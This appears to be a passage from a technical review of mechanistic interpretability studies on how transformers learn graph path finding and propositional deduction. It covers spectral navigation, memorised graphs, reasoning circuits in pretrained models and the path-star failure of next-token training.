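$$\bar{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.71 & 0 \\ -0.71 & 1 & -0.71 \\ 0 & -0.71 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A spectral decomposition finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors that it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues, which are the stretching factors. The eigenvalues here are 0, 1 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 reflects only how many neighbours each edge has, so it isn't useful for navigation. The one for the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, varies as gradually as possible across the graph. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every edge:

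| Edge | Coordinate from eigenvalue 1 | Coordinate from eigenvalue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (1,3) | 0 | −0.71 |
| (3,4) | −0.71 | 0.50 |

The first coordinate puts the edges in their order along the path. Cohen and colleagues use coordinates like these in an algorithm they call Spectral Line Navigation (SLN):

1. Compute the eigenvectors for the k smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the line graph, so that every edge has k coordinates.
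2. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the target.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
4. Find the closest pair, and move along its first edge to the other end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the current node is the target.

To get from node 1 to node 4 in the example with k = 1, the algorithm compares (1,2) and (1,3) with the target's only edge, (3,4). The distances are 1.41 and 0.71, so it moves to node 3. The edge (3,4) now touches both the current node and the target. Its distance from itself is 0, so the next move is to node 4. The algorithm never works out the whole path before it moves.

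SLN reached 99.32% accuracy on the test set, compared with the model's 99.42%, but this probably overstates how well SLN does. One coordinate was enough for roughly 80% of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues increased k, the number of coordinates, for the others. They report the k needed to find the shortest path in each case. This suggests that they chose k using the correct answer, which the model doesn't have.

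Using more coordinates can make the distances less useful. With both coordinates in the example, the distances from (3,4) become 1.41 for the wrong edge and 1.40 for the right one. In any graph, if k includes all the non-zero eigenvalues, the distance between two edges depends only on how many neighbours each has.

### Does the model use these coordinates?

The attention patterns fit the second step of the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues found one type of head in the second layer that attends to the markers of edges touching the current node, and another that attends to the markers of edges touching the target. In the four-head model, with each pattern scaled to a maximum of 1, the current-node head's attention averaged 0.75 on the relevant edges and 0.03 on the others. The target head's attention averaged 0.87 and 0.04. The patterns were less distinct on paths with fewer than four nodes,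 so the model may use a simpler method for those.

The evidence for the coordinates comes from the embeddings, the vectors at the edge markers after the first layer. Cohen and colleagues reduced these to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and compared the distances between all pairs of edges with the distances in the spectral coordinates. Across 10,000 graphs, with four components and four eigenvectors, the cosine similarity between the two sets of distances was 0.93 for the one-head model and 0.91 for the models with two and four heads. In a smaller sample, the correlation for the four-head model was 0.92. The eight-head model had the weakest match, 0.83, although accuracy generally rose with the number of heads.

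These figures show that edges close in the graph tend to be close in the embeddings. They are weaker evidence that the coordinates are specifically spectral. Spectral distance usually increases with the number of steps between two edges, so an embedding based on step counts could also score well. Cohen and colleagues did not compare the two measures.

The causal mask creates another difficulty, because the marker of the first edge in the list can attend only to that edge and the start of the prompt, so its vector can't show where the edge lies in the graph. To reduce this problem, Cohen and colleagues averaged the distances over 100 shufflings of each graph, but the model has to answer from a single shuffling, in which the early markers lack most of the information. In the first layer, positions after the edge list can already attend to every edge, so some of the computation may happen at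 those positions.

Cohen and colleagues also predicted how wide the model has to be. A graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, so the Laplacian has up to 45 rows, and they expected models with shorter vectors to fail. Models with vectors of 64 numbers learned the task, while those with 32 did not. A model with 32 could still learn the task on graphs with no more than 25 edges, but not on graphs with 35. The prediction held, but any method that packs the entire edge list into one vector would probably have a similar threshold. The main models had vectors of 512 numbers, more than ten for every possible edge. In theory, models of constant depth can solve connectivity if their width grows with the graph, so it is less surprising that two layers are enough here than it would be on large graphs.

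The evidence does not include an intervention. One option in the four-node example would be to exchange the positions of (1,2) and (1,3) along the main components while leaving the rest of each vector alone. If the model navigates by these positions, it should then move to node 2, and removing the components altogether should make it choose poorly between branches. An easier test would be to check whether the model and SLN make mistakes on the same problems. The model's failures are concentrated where many paths are only slightly longer than the shortest one, but Cohen and colleagues do not report whether SLN also fails on those problems. Without such evidence, their view that the model's algorithm can be interpreted completely is stronger than the data support.

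### A graph the prompt never shows

In all the experiments so far, the prompt contained the graph. A model can also learn one fixed graph from many training examples and then answer questions about it from memory. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models on a source and a target, followed by a path between them. At test time, the models received only a new source and target from the same graph.

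They proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can solve this task if its vectors are about as long as the number of nodes. Its weights contain two tables. One records which nodes each node has edges to, and the other records which nodes can reach each target. In the simplified model they analysed, the probability of moving from node i to node k on the way to target t is

$$P(k \mid i, t) \propto \exp\left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right)$$

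The first term is high if there is an edge from i to k, and the second is high if k can reach t. Both are high only for a node that meets both conditions.

Training fills in the second table only partly. It records that k can reach t if a training path to t passed through k after leaving its source. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6→7, and the test asks for a path from 1 to 5. The correct first move is 2, since node 2 leads to 3 and from there to 5. But no training path to 5 went through 2. With one point for each recorded fact, the scores are:

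| Candidate | Edge from 1 | On a training path to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model can't distinguish the correct move from the wrong branch, or even from moves that don't exist.

Experiments with ordinary transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes mostly agreed. In the one-layer models inspected, pairs that were reachable but not recorded had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs. Accuracy was usually much lower when a path required joining several training segments, even with six layers and six heads. The models also reached nearly 100% on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, but none of its test problems required joining segments.

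Wang and colleagues prove this limitation only for a simplified model, though they describe it as fundamental to current transformers. The model's token vectors are fixed, each with a single 1 in its own position, so every pair of nodes is equally far apart and training can't move related nodes closer together. Ordinary transformers can learn their token vectors, and later work found that this makes a large difference.

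### Which graphs have learnable connectivity

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) asked four-layer models a simpler question, whether a path leads from one given node to another. The models trained on nearly all pairs of nodes from one graph and were tested on the rest. They therefore saw many examples of long-range reachability and did not have to work out every connection from single edges.

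Roy and Saparov expected the task to be easy on grid graphs. In a two-dimensional grid, each node has a row and a column number, and edges lead only to the next row or the next column. One node can reach another if neither number has to decrease. For example, node (1,3) can reach (4,5) but not (4,2). A model that learns these coordinates can answer with two comparisons, however long the path is.

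On grids with 100 nodes, the models were nearly perfect, and wider models generalized better. When Roy and Saparov trained models on graphs made up of separate chains, test accuracy was about 80% with 100 nodes in ten chains. By their description, at least two-thirds of the test pairs in such a graph have the answer "no", so always answering "no" would be right at least two-thirds of the time. Increasing the token vectors from 32 to 1,024 numbers did not help.

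Accuracy improved with larger graphs. With ten chains, it approached 100% for 200 nodes or more. Five-dimensional grids were difficult with 100 nodes and much easier with 400, while wider models brought little improvement.

Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to separate chains being hard to embed in few dimensions. One dimension is indeed not enough for the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, but two are:

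| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both numbers increase along a chain, but between chains one increases and the other decreases, so the grid rule gives the correct answer that no path exists. The same construction works for any number of chains. By Roy and Saparov's definition, these graphs count as two-dimensional grid graphs, so low dimension alone can't explain why they are harder.

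The amount of useful data is a better explanation, which Roy and Saparov also suggest. In a 10-by-10 grid, 2,925 of the 9,900 ordered pairs of nodes are connected, compared with only 450 in ten chains of ten nodes. Extending the chains to 40 nodes each raises the number to 7,800, which gives the model many more examples to learn the order within each chain from. Roy and Saparov did not examine the trained vectors, so the idea that the successful models learned coordinates is still a hypothesis.

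### Distance in the node vectors

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, examined the vectors. They used path-star graphs, which models trained on next-token prediction often fail to solve when the graph is in the prompt. Here they trained the model on the edges of one fixed graph and on some of the paths from its centre to its leaves, then tested it on leaves whose complete paths it had never seen.

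As in the tree task, the hardest token is the first step, which would take up to ten look-ups by backward chaining. Noroozizadeh and colleagues made the task harder by training only on this step, for 75% of the leaves. All paths had the same length, so the model could not learn from shorter ones first. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the remaining leaves was as high as 100%. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

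They explain this by contrasting two ways to store the same edges. In associative memory, the node vectors Φ are arbitrary labels, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves carry the structure:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{T} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The first score is high only if u and v share an edge, while the second can also be high for nodes several edges apart. If all the nodes on one arm of the star have similar vectors, the model can pick the centre's neighbour whose vector best matches the leaf's, using one comparison instead of ten dependent look-ups.

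The trained vectors had this structure, with each leaf's vector closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms. The same pattern appeared when the model trained only on edges. After Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the first step alone, it did well on unseen leaves. Models failed at the path task when they froze the node vectors during training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that learning the task depends on learning the vectors, although freezing them could hinder training in other ways.

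One possible explanation for how training on single edges produces information about distant nodes comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, A. The entries of A^ℓ count the routes of ℓ steps between each pair of nodes. A^ℓ has the same eigenvectors as A, but each eigenvalue is raised to the power ℓ. Eigenvalues of 2 and 1, for example, become 1,024 and 1 after ten steps. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe long-range structure, and node vectors built mainly from them reflect it too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed that training a very simple network with one matrix of node vectors kept these directions and filtered out the others, even when the vectors were long enough to hold them all. They propose that a similar effect occurs in the transformer, mixed with some associative memory.

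Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open the question of why a transformer tends to learn geometric rather than associative memory. On a tiny path-star graph, an associative solution appeared after two training steps, while the geometric one took about 100. For sparse graphs, neither is much more compact than the other.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models in *ALPINE* failed, unlike theirs, because Wang and colleagues trained them only on paths and not on separate edges. Success on the large path-star graphs also required training on each edge in both directions, and results were most stable with padding tokens. Path-star graphs are also a favourable case, since identifying the arm a leaf belongs to gives the answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report success on some harder graphs, but caution that it is unclear how far the result extends to other structures or to natural language.

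These models can still perform only a limited number of dependent steps in a forward pass, but they need few of them to answer a question because thousands of training steps have already combined the edges. This works only if the graph stays the same.

### Recall when the graph is in the prompt

A model may rely on memory even when its input includes the graph. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer models on small subgraphs of one larger graph. They used circuit tracing, which replaces hard-to-read parts of the network with more interpretable features and follows how these contribute to a particular output.

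On a problem whose answer was 4→5→7, the trace showed the model combining the edges (4,5) and (5,7) before it predicted 5. Dai and colleagues call this token merging. It resembles path merging, but their measure only counts how many of the traced tokens are relevant to the answer. It doesn't test whether combining them produces the answer, and joining two edges is weak evidence about longer searches. The model combined the relevant edges in the first two layers for sparser graphs and mostly in the third for denser ones.

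Dai and colleagues also gave the model a single node as the prompt, and it could name that node's neighbours in the larger graph. When the larger graph had only 10 nodes, the model learned to find paths from memory, with no edges in the prompt, before it learned to use only the edges it was given. With 50 nodes, it learned to use the prompt sooner, but some of its paths still included edges that were in the larger graph and not in the prompt. A test on "new" graphs can therefore overstate how well a model uses the prompt if their edges come from a graph the model has already learned.

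Deleting an edge of the correct path from the prompt would reveal this kind of recall, because a model that relied on the prompt would have to change its route. Randomly relabelling the nodes, which Brinkmann, Saparov, Cohen and their colleagues all did in some form, prevents such recall. A correct path then shows that the model has computed something about this particular graph, but not that it has searched. Backward chaining and path merging both identify nodes between the start and the goal, so changing what the model stores about those nodes should change its move. A model that navigates by coordinates only has to identify which available edge is closest to the goal. Search and coordinate navigation would also differ on graphs where the closest edge is not on the shortest path, since a model that searches could still answer correctly.

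## Circuits for propositional deduction

Path finding corresponds to deduction with single-premise rules. Researchers have also studied deduction with rules that can have several premises, in small transformers and in pretrained language models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the problems were much shorter.

### Facts, rules and queries

A problem in propositional logic gives a set of facts and rules, and asks whether some other statement follows from them. Here is an example with five rules:

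```
Rules:  A → C    B → D    C and D → E    F → G    G → H
Facts:  A, B, F
Query:  E
```

These rules are Horn clauses, which have any number of premises joined by "and" and at most one conclusion. A fact is a Horn clause without premises. Forward chaining starts from the facts and, in each round, applies every rule whose premises are all established. Backward chaining starts from the query and replaces each statement with the premises of a rule that concludes it.

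| | Forward: newly established | Backward: still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, F | E |
| Round 1 | C, D, G | C, D |
| Round 2 | E, H | A, B (both facts) |

Forward chaining also derives G and H, which the query doesn't need. Backward chaining skips them but has to track both C and D.

We can draw this problem as a graph with an edge from each premise to its conclusion. If we remove the fact B, the path A→C→E is still there but E no longer follows, so path finding would give the wrong answer. An "or" doesn't cause this difficulty, because "C or D implies E" is equivalent to the two rules C→E and D→E.

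Horn clauses also make it harder to save depth by joining intermediate results. In a graph, the record of a node only has to list the nodes that lead to it. For Horn clauses, it has to list the combinations of statements that together are enough to derive a statement. Suppose E follows from C and D together, C follows from either A or I, and D follows from either B or J. Then E has four sufficient combinations: A and B, A and J, I and B, or I and J. If E required ten such premises instead of two, there would be 1,024.

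*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that Horn deduction takes only linear time but is P-complete, so every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into a Horn problem. A method that solved all Horn problems in logarithmic depth would make those problems highly parallelizable too, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Reachability, by contrast, needs only logarithmic depth.

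### One round of rules per layer

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) proved in *Logicbreaks* that a single layer with one attention head can carry out one round of forward chaining. For a problem with n statements, they encode each rule as a vector of 2n numbers, where the first half marks the premises and the second half marks the conclusion. They encode the current facts like a rule without premises, so the first half of that vector is all zeros.

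One way to find the applicable rules is to give each rule a score of minus the number of premises still missing:

| Rule | Score at the start | Score after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | 0 | 0 |
| B → D | 0 | 0 |
| C and D → E | −2 | 0 |
| F → G | 0 | 0 |
| G → H | −1 | 0 |

The head attends equally to all vectors with a score of 0 and averages their second halves. A threshold then turns every non-zero entry into 1. The vector for the facts always scores 0, so earlier results carry over to the next round. Real attention also gives a little weight to the other rules, and the threshold has to filter this out.

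Xue and colleagues' model appends the result of each round to its input and runs the same layer again. A model with several such layers could instead perform one round per layer in a single forward pass.

Attention can also perform backward chaining. In *Implementing Derivations of Definite Logic Programs with Self-Attention Networks* (2024), a vector marks the statements still to prove. One attention step selects all rules that conclude any of these statements and marks their premises instead. In the paper's example, E is replaced by C and D, which are then replaced by A and B. The paper's proof covers only problems in which each statement is the conclusion of exactly one rule. If several rules had the same conclusion, their premises would end up in the same vector, and the model could not tell whether it had to prove all of them or only those of one rule.

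These constructions prove that one layer per round is enough, but not that it is necessary. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* argues that a derivation of δ rounds needs at least δ layers, but it assumes that attention performs only one sequential retrieval per layer. The corresponding limit of one edge per layer for graphs does not hold for models that merge paths. But because Horn deduction is P-complete, a general method for skipping rounds is much less likely to exist than one for skipping edges in graphs.

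### Small transformers that write proofs

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, trained small transformers to write out proofs. Each problem has two chains of rules with no variables in common. One chain ends in a rule with "and" or "or", while the other, the linear chain, has only single-premise rules. The query is the last variable of either chain. With "or" in place of "and", and B now false, the five-rule example has the same format:

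```
Rules:   G implies H. A implies C. C or D implies E. F implies G. B implies D.
Facts:   F true. B false. A true.
Query:   E
Answer:  A true. A implies C; C true. C or D implies E; E true.
```

The rules and facts come in random order, and the variables are drawn from a pool of 80. The model has to give the shortest proof, which here leaves out B because one true premise is enough. If a rule's premises are not satisfied, the model should call the rule's conclusion "undetermined", since the rule doesn't make it false.

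As in path finding, the first token of the answer is the hardest. For the linear chain, it is always the starting variable, F. For the other chain, it depends on the operator and the facts:

| Operator | One starting variable true, one false | Both true or both false |
|---|---|---|
| or | the true one | either |
| and | the false one | either |

The models have attention layers but no MLPs. The smallest one that answered every test problem correctly had three layers with three heads each. Models with three layers and two heads typically exceeded 97% accuracy, but some training runs failed.

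When the query is about the linear chain, the three-layer model has computed the answer by the end of layer 2. A linear probe at the query position could then identify the start of the chain with more than 97% accuracy. The heads in layer 3 put over 90% of their attention on the query position and mostly pass the answer on. When the query is about the operator chain, they put less than 5% of their attention there and attend to the rules and facts instead.

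A signal that layer 2 writes at the query position determines this behaviour. Hong and colleagues estimated it by averaging the layer's output over 1,000 problems about the linear chain. When they subtracted this average on 500 new problems of the same kind, the model consistently gave the correct first token for the operator chain.

In those problems, the query token still named the last variable of the linear chain. Layer 3 can therefore answer queries about the operator chain without the name of the queried variable, as long as it receives the right signal. This works because each problem has only one chain of each type. The signal could not distinguish two operator chains, so the model has probably learned something narrower than general backward chaining.

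Adding the average to problems about the operator chain moved over 95% of layer 3's attention to the query position, but on more than 90% of problems the model did not then name the start of the linear chain, probably because it had not computed that answer. In a later revision of the study, titled *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues report that probes on these problems identified the start of the linear chain with at most 32.7% accuracy at any layer and any position from the query onwards, about the same as choosing randomly among the three facts.

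For the operator chain, the model narrows down the answer in stages. After layer 2, a probe at the answer position always gives a true variable if the operator is "or" and a false one if it is "and". In the example, this could be A or F. In layer 3, two heads then attend to the rules and the third attends to the facts. A probe on the combined output of the first two identifies the two starting variables of the operator chain, A and B, with over 98% accuracy. The answer is A, the only variable in both sets. Hong and colleagues suggest that layer 3 finds it by matching the two sets, but have not fully confirmed this.

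They did test whether the model uses the operator information. They replaced the layer-2 vector at the answer position with one from the same problem with the opposite operator, and accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. This effect is larger than it seems, because when both starting variables have the same truth value, either is a valid first token for both operators. If true and false are equally likely, this applies to half of the problems, so accuracy would fall only to about 50% even if the model relied completely on the vector.

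### Four kinds of heads in pretrained models

Hong and colleagues then studied three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, on a simpler problem in which each chain has only one rule. For example, the rules might be "X or Y implies Z" and "V implies W", where X and V are true and Y is false. The answer starts with X if the query is Z, and with V if the query is W. The prompt includes six solved examples.

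Mistral-7B chose the correct first token in 96% of questions about the linear chain but 70% of those about the "or" chain. Choosing randomly between the two premises of the "or" rule would give 50%, so the model does the harder part of the task only moderately well.

To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues patched activations between two prompts that differed only in the query. They found four families of heads that were similar in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B (layers counted from 0):

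| Family | Attention | What it contributes | Mistral layers | Gemma layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | from the query to the conclusion of the matching rule | which rule is relevant | 9, 12, 14 | 19, 21–23 |
| Rule-moving | from the final position to the query | copies this to the final position | 13, 15 | 20, 23, 24 |
| Fact-processing | from the final position to the facts | which premise is true | 14, 16 | 24–26 |
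| Decision | from the final position to the correct variable | the first token of the answer | 17, 19 | 28, 30 |

In Mistral, the clearest rule-locating head put 93% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule. Patching the values of a rule-moving head in the next layer changed the answer, but patching its queries or keys had little effect. This head therefore seems to attend to the query position whatever the question is, and to copy the information there.

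Two more patching experiments tested these roles. In the first, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules and patched only the keys in the rules section. In Mistral, this increased the loss most for the rule-locating heads, as expected if they search for the rule. In the second, they made X false and Y true and patched keys in the facts section. Only the keys of the layer-16 group that includes the fact-processing heads had a clear effect, moving the model about a third of the way to the new answer. This supports the role of these heads but also means they account for only part of the model's use of the facts.

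In their main test, Hong and colleagues checked whether the four families are sufficient to change the answer when the query changes. They ran the model on one prompt but froze the output of every head to its value on the other prompt, then unfroze only the heads in the circuit, 14 in Mistral and 13 in Gemma. The results below give the difference between the logits of the two answers, relative to its normal value. A score of 1 means the model fully switches to the new answer, and −1 means it keeps the old one.

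| Unfrozen heads | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| Without rule-moving heads | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Without fact-processing heads | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Without decision heads | −0.89 | −1.11 |

With all four families, the switch is almost complete, which is strong evidence that the circuit includes the main components. Hong and colleagues write that removing any one family from the Gemma circuit makes the effect almost trivial. This overstates the result for the fact-processing heads, since the score still rises from −1.00 to 0.17 without them, which is 60% of the full effect.

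"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the 14 heads could not solve the problem by themselves. The two prompts contain the same rules and facts, so a frozen head still supplies any information that does not depend on the query. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may do a lot of preparation, and they call sufficiency tests for reasoning circuits a major open problem.

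For Gemma-2-27B, their computing budget allowed only a less thorough analysis, and they report no sufficiency test. Most of its heads resembled those in Gemma-2-9B. They also tested the larger model on "and" rules and found two heads in layer 23 that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. These heads had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads when the operator changed.

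### More rules and a second step

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider range of problems in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The problems cover 11 categories of rules, such as De Morgan's laws and distributivity. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. The model must answer "True" or "False" immediately, even in two-step problems, where it first has to work out an intermediate variable M.

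One experiment replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time, and measured how much this made the answers worse. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. Two-step problems showed the same order, but the later processing was spread over more layers.

The last stage follows at least partly from the transformer architecture. In the final layer, only the vector at the last position can affect the answer, so late effects have to be in the query block. The order of the other two stages is more informative. It stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, although the stages moved closer together.

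In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed one fact and patched individual positions. The effect moved from the changed truth value to the last token of the expression, and then to the last token of the query. In the middle layers, the effect also shifted from the truth values to variable names, which they interpret as variables in the expression receiving their values. But they illustrate this with prompts where the expression comes first and where, by their own account, no token in the expression can carry information about the changed fact, so it isn't clear which positions are responsible.

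On harder problems, the truth values in the prompt continued to affect the answer in later layers. The correlation with difficulty averaged 0.45 across models and prompt orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model uses the facts again when its intermediate results can't hold everything it needs.

They also sorted attention heads into three types. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads collect information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the truth values. To test these types, they replaced the outputs of the top heads of each type with averages. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one changed as follows:

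| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads of no type | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Replacing random heads in Qwen3 made almost no difference, so the classification picks out heads that matter in that model. The evidence from the other models is weaker. In Llama, replacing eight heads had about the same effect as replacing 64, whichever type they were, and in Mistral, replacing random heads also did serious damage.

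Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts for which the model answered both versions correctly. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models did so on about 75% of pairs, Llama on 38% and Mistral on 35%. A model that guessed each answer independently would get both right 25% of the time, so Llama and Mistral may have answered some of the analysed pairs correctly by chance. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that all the models share one method.

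### Comparison with path finding

The rule-locating heads most closely resemble the tree model's deduction heads. Both start from the statement to be proved, find where it appears as a conclusion, and retrieve information about the rule or edge that leads to it. Mistral presumably also needs a step that connects a rule's premises to its conclusion, like the copying in the tree model's first layer. But that step would not respond to the query, and Hong and colleagues looked for heads that do.

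The models also store information in similar places. Some of the rule-locating heads attend to the full stop after the relevant rule, and Chen and colleagues found that information collects at the last token of each part of the prompt. The tree model likewise reuses positions as registers once it no longer needs their original content.

Neither study found a series of deduction heads moving from one rule to the next, or anything like path merging, but the problems were too short to require either. Hong and colleagues' pretrained models had to use only one rule, their small transformer had chains of two, and Chen and colleagues' problems had at most two steps. By comparison, Saparov and colleagues' path-finding models handled lookaheads of up to 20. Mistral's circuit for a single rule spans layers 9 to 19, but a second rule would not necessarily take another ten layers.

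The problems also provide little evidence about how models handle rules that need two derived premises. In Hong and colleagues' longer problems, C is established exactly when A is true, and D exactly when B is true. The small model can therefore choose its first token by comparing A and B, without deriving C or D. Chen and colleagues' two-step problems do require an intermediate value, M, but their main patching experiment changes a stated fact and everything that depends on it. Changing only the model's representation of M would test more directly whether the model derives M and then uses it.

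## Why next-token training can fail to teach path finding

Transformers can fail to learn path finding even when a few look-ups are enough to solve the problem. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task on which models do no better than guessing after ordinary training, although a small change to the training can bring some of them close to 100% accuracy. The tree model learned a similar task from ordinary training alone, so comparing the two tasks helps show what the training data must provide.

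### A star with five arms

The task uses path-star graphs, like those in Saparov and colleagues' star distribution. This one has five chains, or arms, each with five nodes including the start:

```
50→12→31→7→88
50→64→9→45→23
50→3→77→20→91
50→58→16→82→40
50→35→6→69→14
```

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, then the start node, 50, and a goal node, such as 23. The model has to write the path 50 64 9 45 23. Only the move from 50 requires a decision, because every later node has a single outgoing edge. A model that guesses an arm at random and follows it to the end is right one time in five. It can do better by tracing the path back from 23 through 45 and 9 to 64, which takes three look-ups.

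Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. At each step of the answer, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. For a prompt p and an answer r₁, r₂, …, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

In the example, the correct earlier tokens make most of the answer easy:

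| Node to predict | Answer so far | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50 | three look-ups back from the goal |
| 9 | 50 64 | follow the edge 64→9 |
| 45 | 50 64 9 | follow the edge 9→45 |
| 23 | 50 64 9 45 | follow the edge 45→23, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a failure in two stages. The model first learns to follow the edge that leaves the previous node, which an induction head can do. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues. Once the model has learned this cheat, the last three nodes no longer contribute to the loss, so the model can learn to search only from predicting the first node.

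A single token is a weak training signal here because if even one of the three look-ups goes wrong, the model ends up at an arbitrary node and predicts no better than before. With ten candidate operations for each step, there would be 1,000 combinations to try, and only one would work. Abbe and colleagues found a similar lack of partial clues in cycle graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that there would be only ten candidates if the model tends to repeat the same operation. Path finding does repeat one operation, so the task is probably easier to learn than their argument implies.

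### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (GPT-Mini) and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels from 0 to 99, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried reversed training, in which the model writes the path from the goal to the start, and teacherless training, in which a meaningless token replaces every earlier token of the answer but the model still has to predict all the nodes. The results are percentages of completely correct paths, and the arms have five nodes unless stated otherwise.

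| Training | Graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 arms | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| | 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| | 5 arms | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| | 10 arms | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| | 20 arms | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | 2 arms | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| | 2 arms of 20 nodes | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| | 5 arms | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| | 10 arms | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
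| | 20 arms | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | 2 arms | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| | 2 arms of 20 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 5 arms | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| | 10 arms | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| | 20 arms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training, accuracy on graphs with up to ten arms stayed close to that of picking an arm at random. The models had memorized the first node for the training graphs, and training the smaller ones for up to 500 epochs did not help. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the start node into the answer as if it were correct. On five-arm graphs, all three models then followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time.

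They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removes the easy tokens, but it still reached only 18.9% accuracy with five arms. Learning to follow edges therefore doesn't interfere with learning to search. The first node is too hard to learn by itself, and because of the shortcut, training on the other nodes doesn't help.

The reversed results show that the models can learn to look up a predecessor, but each token of the reversed path needs only one look-up, so they don't show that the models could work out the first node of the forward path. The teacherless results are better evidence that they could. Without the earlier nodes as input, GPT-2 Large had to find the first node from the prompt alone, and it succeeded with up to ten arms. Its accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's copy of the tree model. But teacherless training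 is an unreliable remedy, because in most settings the models could not even fit the training data. The only model to succeed from scratch was GPT-Mini, on the smallest graph.

### Is teacher forcing the cause?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) tested other explanations with small models trained from scratch. Each arm had five nodes, and each experiment used 11 random seeds. A run counted as successful if the model got at least 95% of paths right. With shuffled edges and standard training, no decoder-only model succeeded, even with two arms.

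One possible cause is the causal mask. The edge 9→45 may come before or after 45→23 in the prompt, and a decoder-only model needs a different rule for each order because information can only move from earlier tokens to later ones. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded. This is weak evidence that the model searches, since it could find the goal and look back a fixed number of positions.

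Overfitting is another possible cause. With 100 labels, there are more than 10³⁹ five-arm problems, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A model can then learn to predict the first node in its training data from accidental associations between the goal and other labels. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal, which made such associations less useful. Decoder-only models overfitted less but still failed when the edges were shuffled. Larger models without a causal mask, trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the answer, succeeded in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms from two to five.

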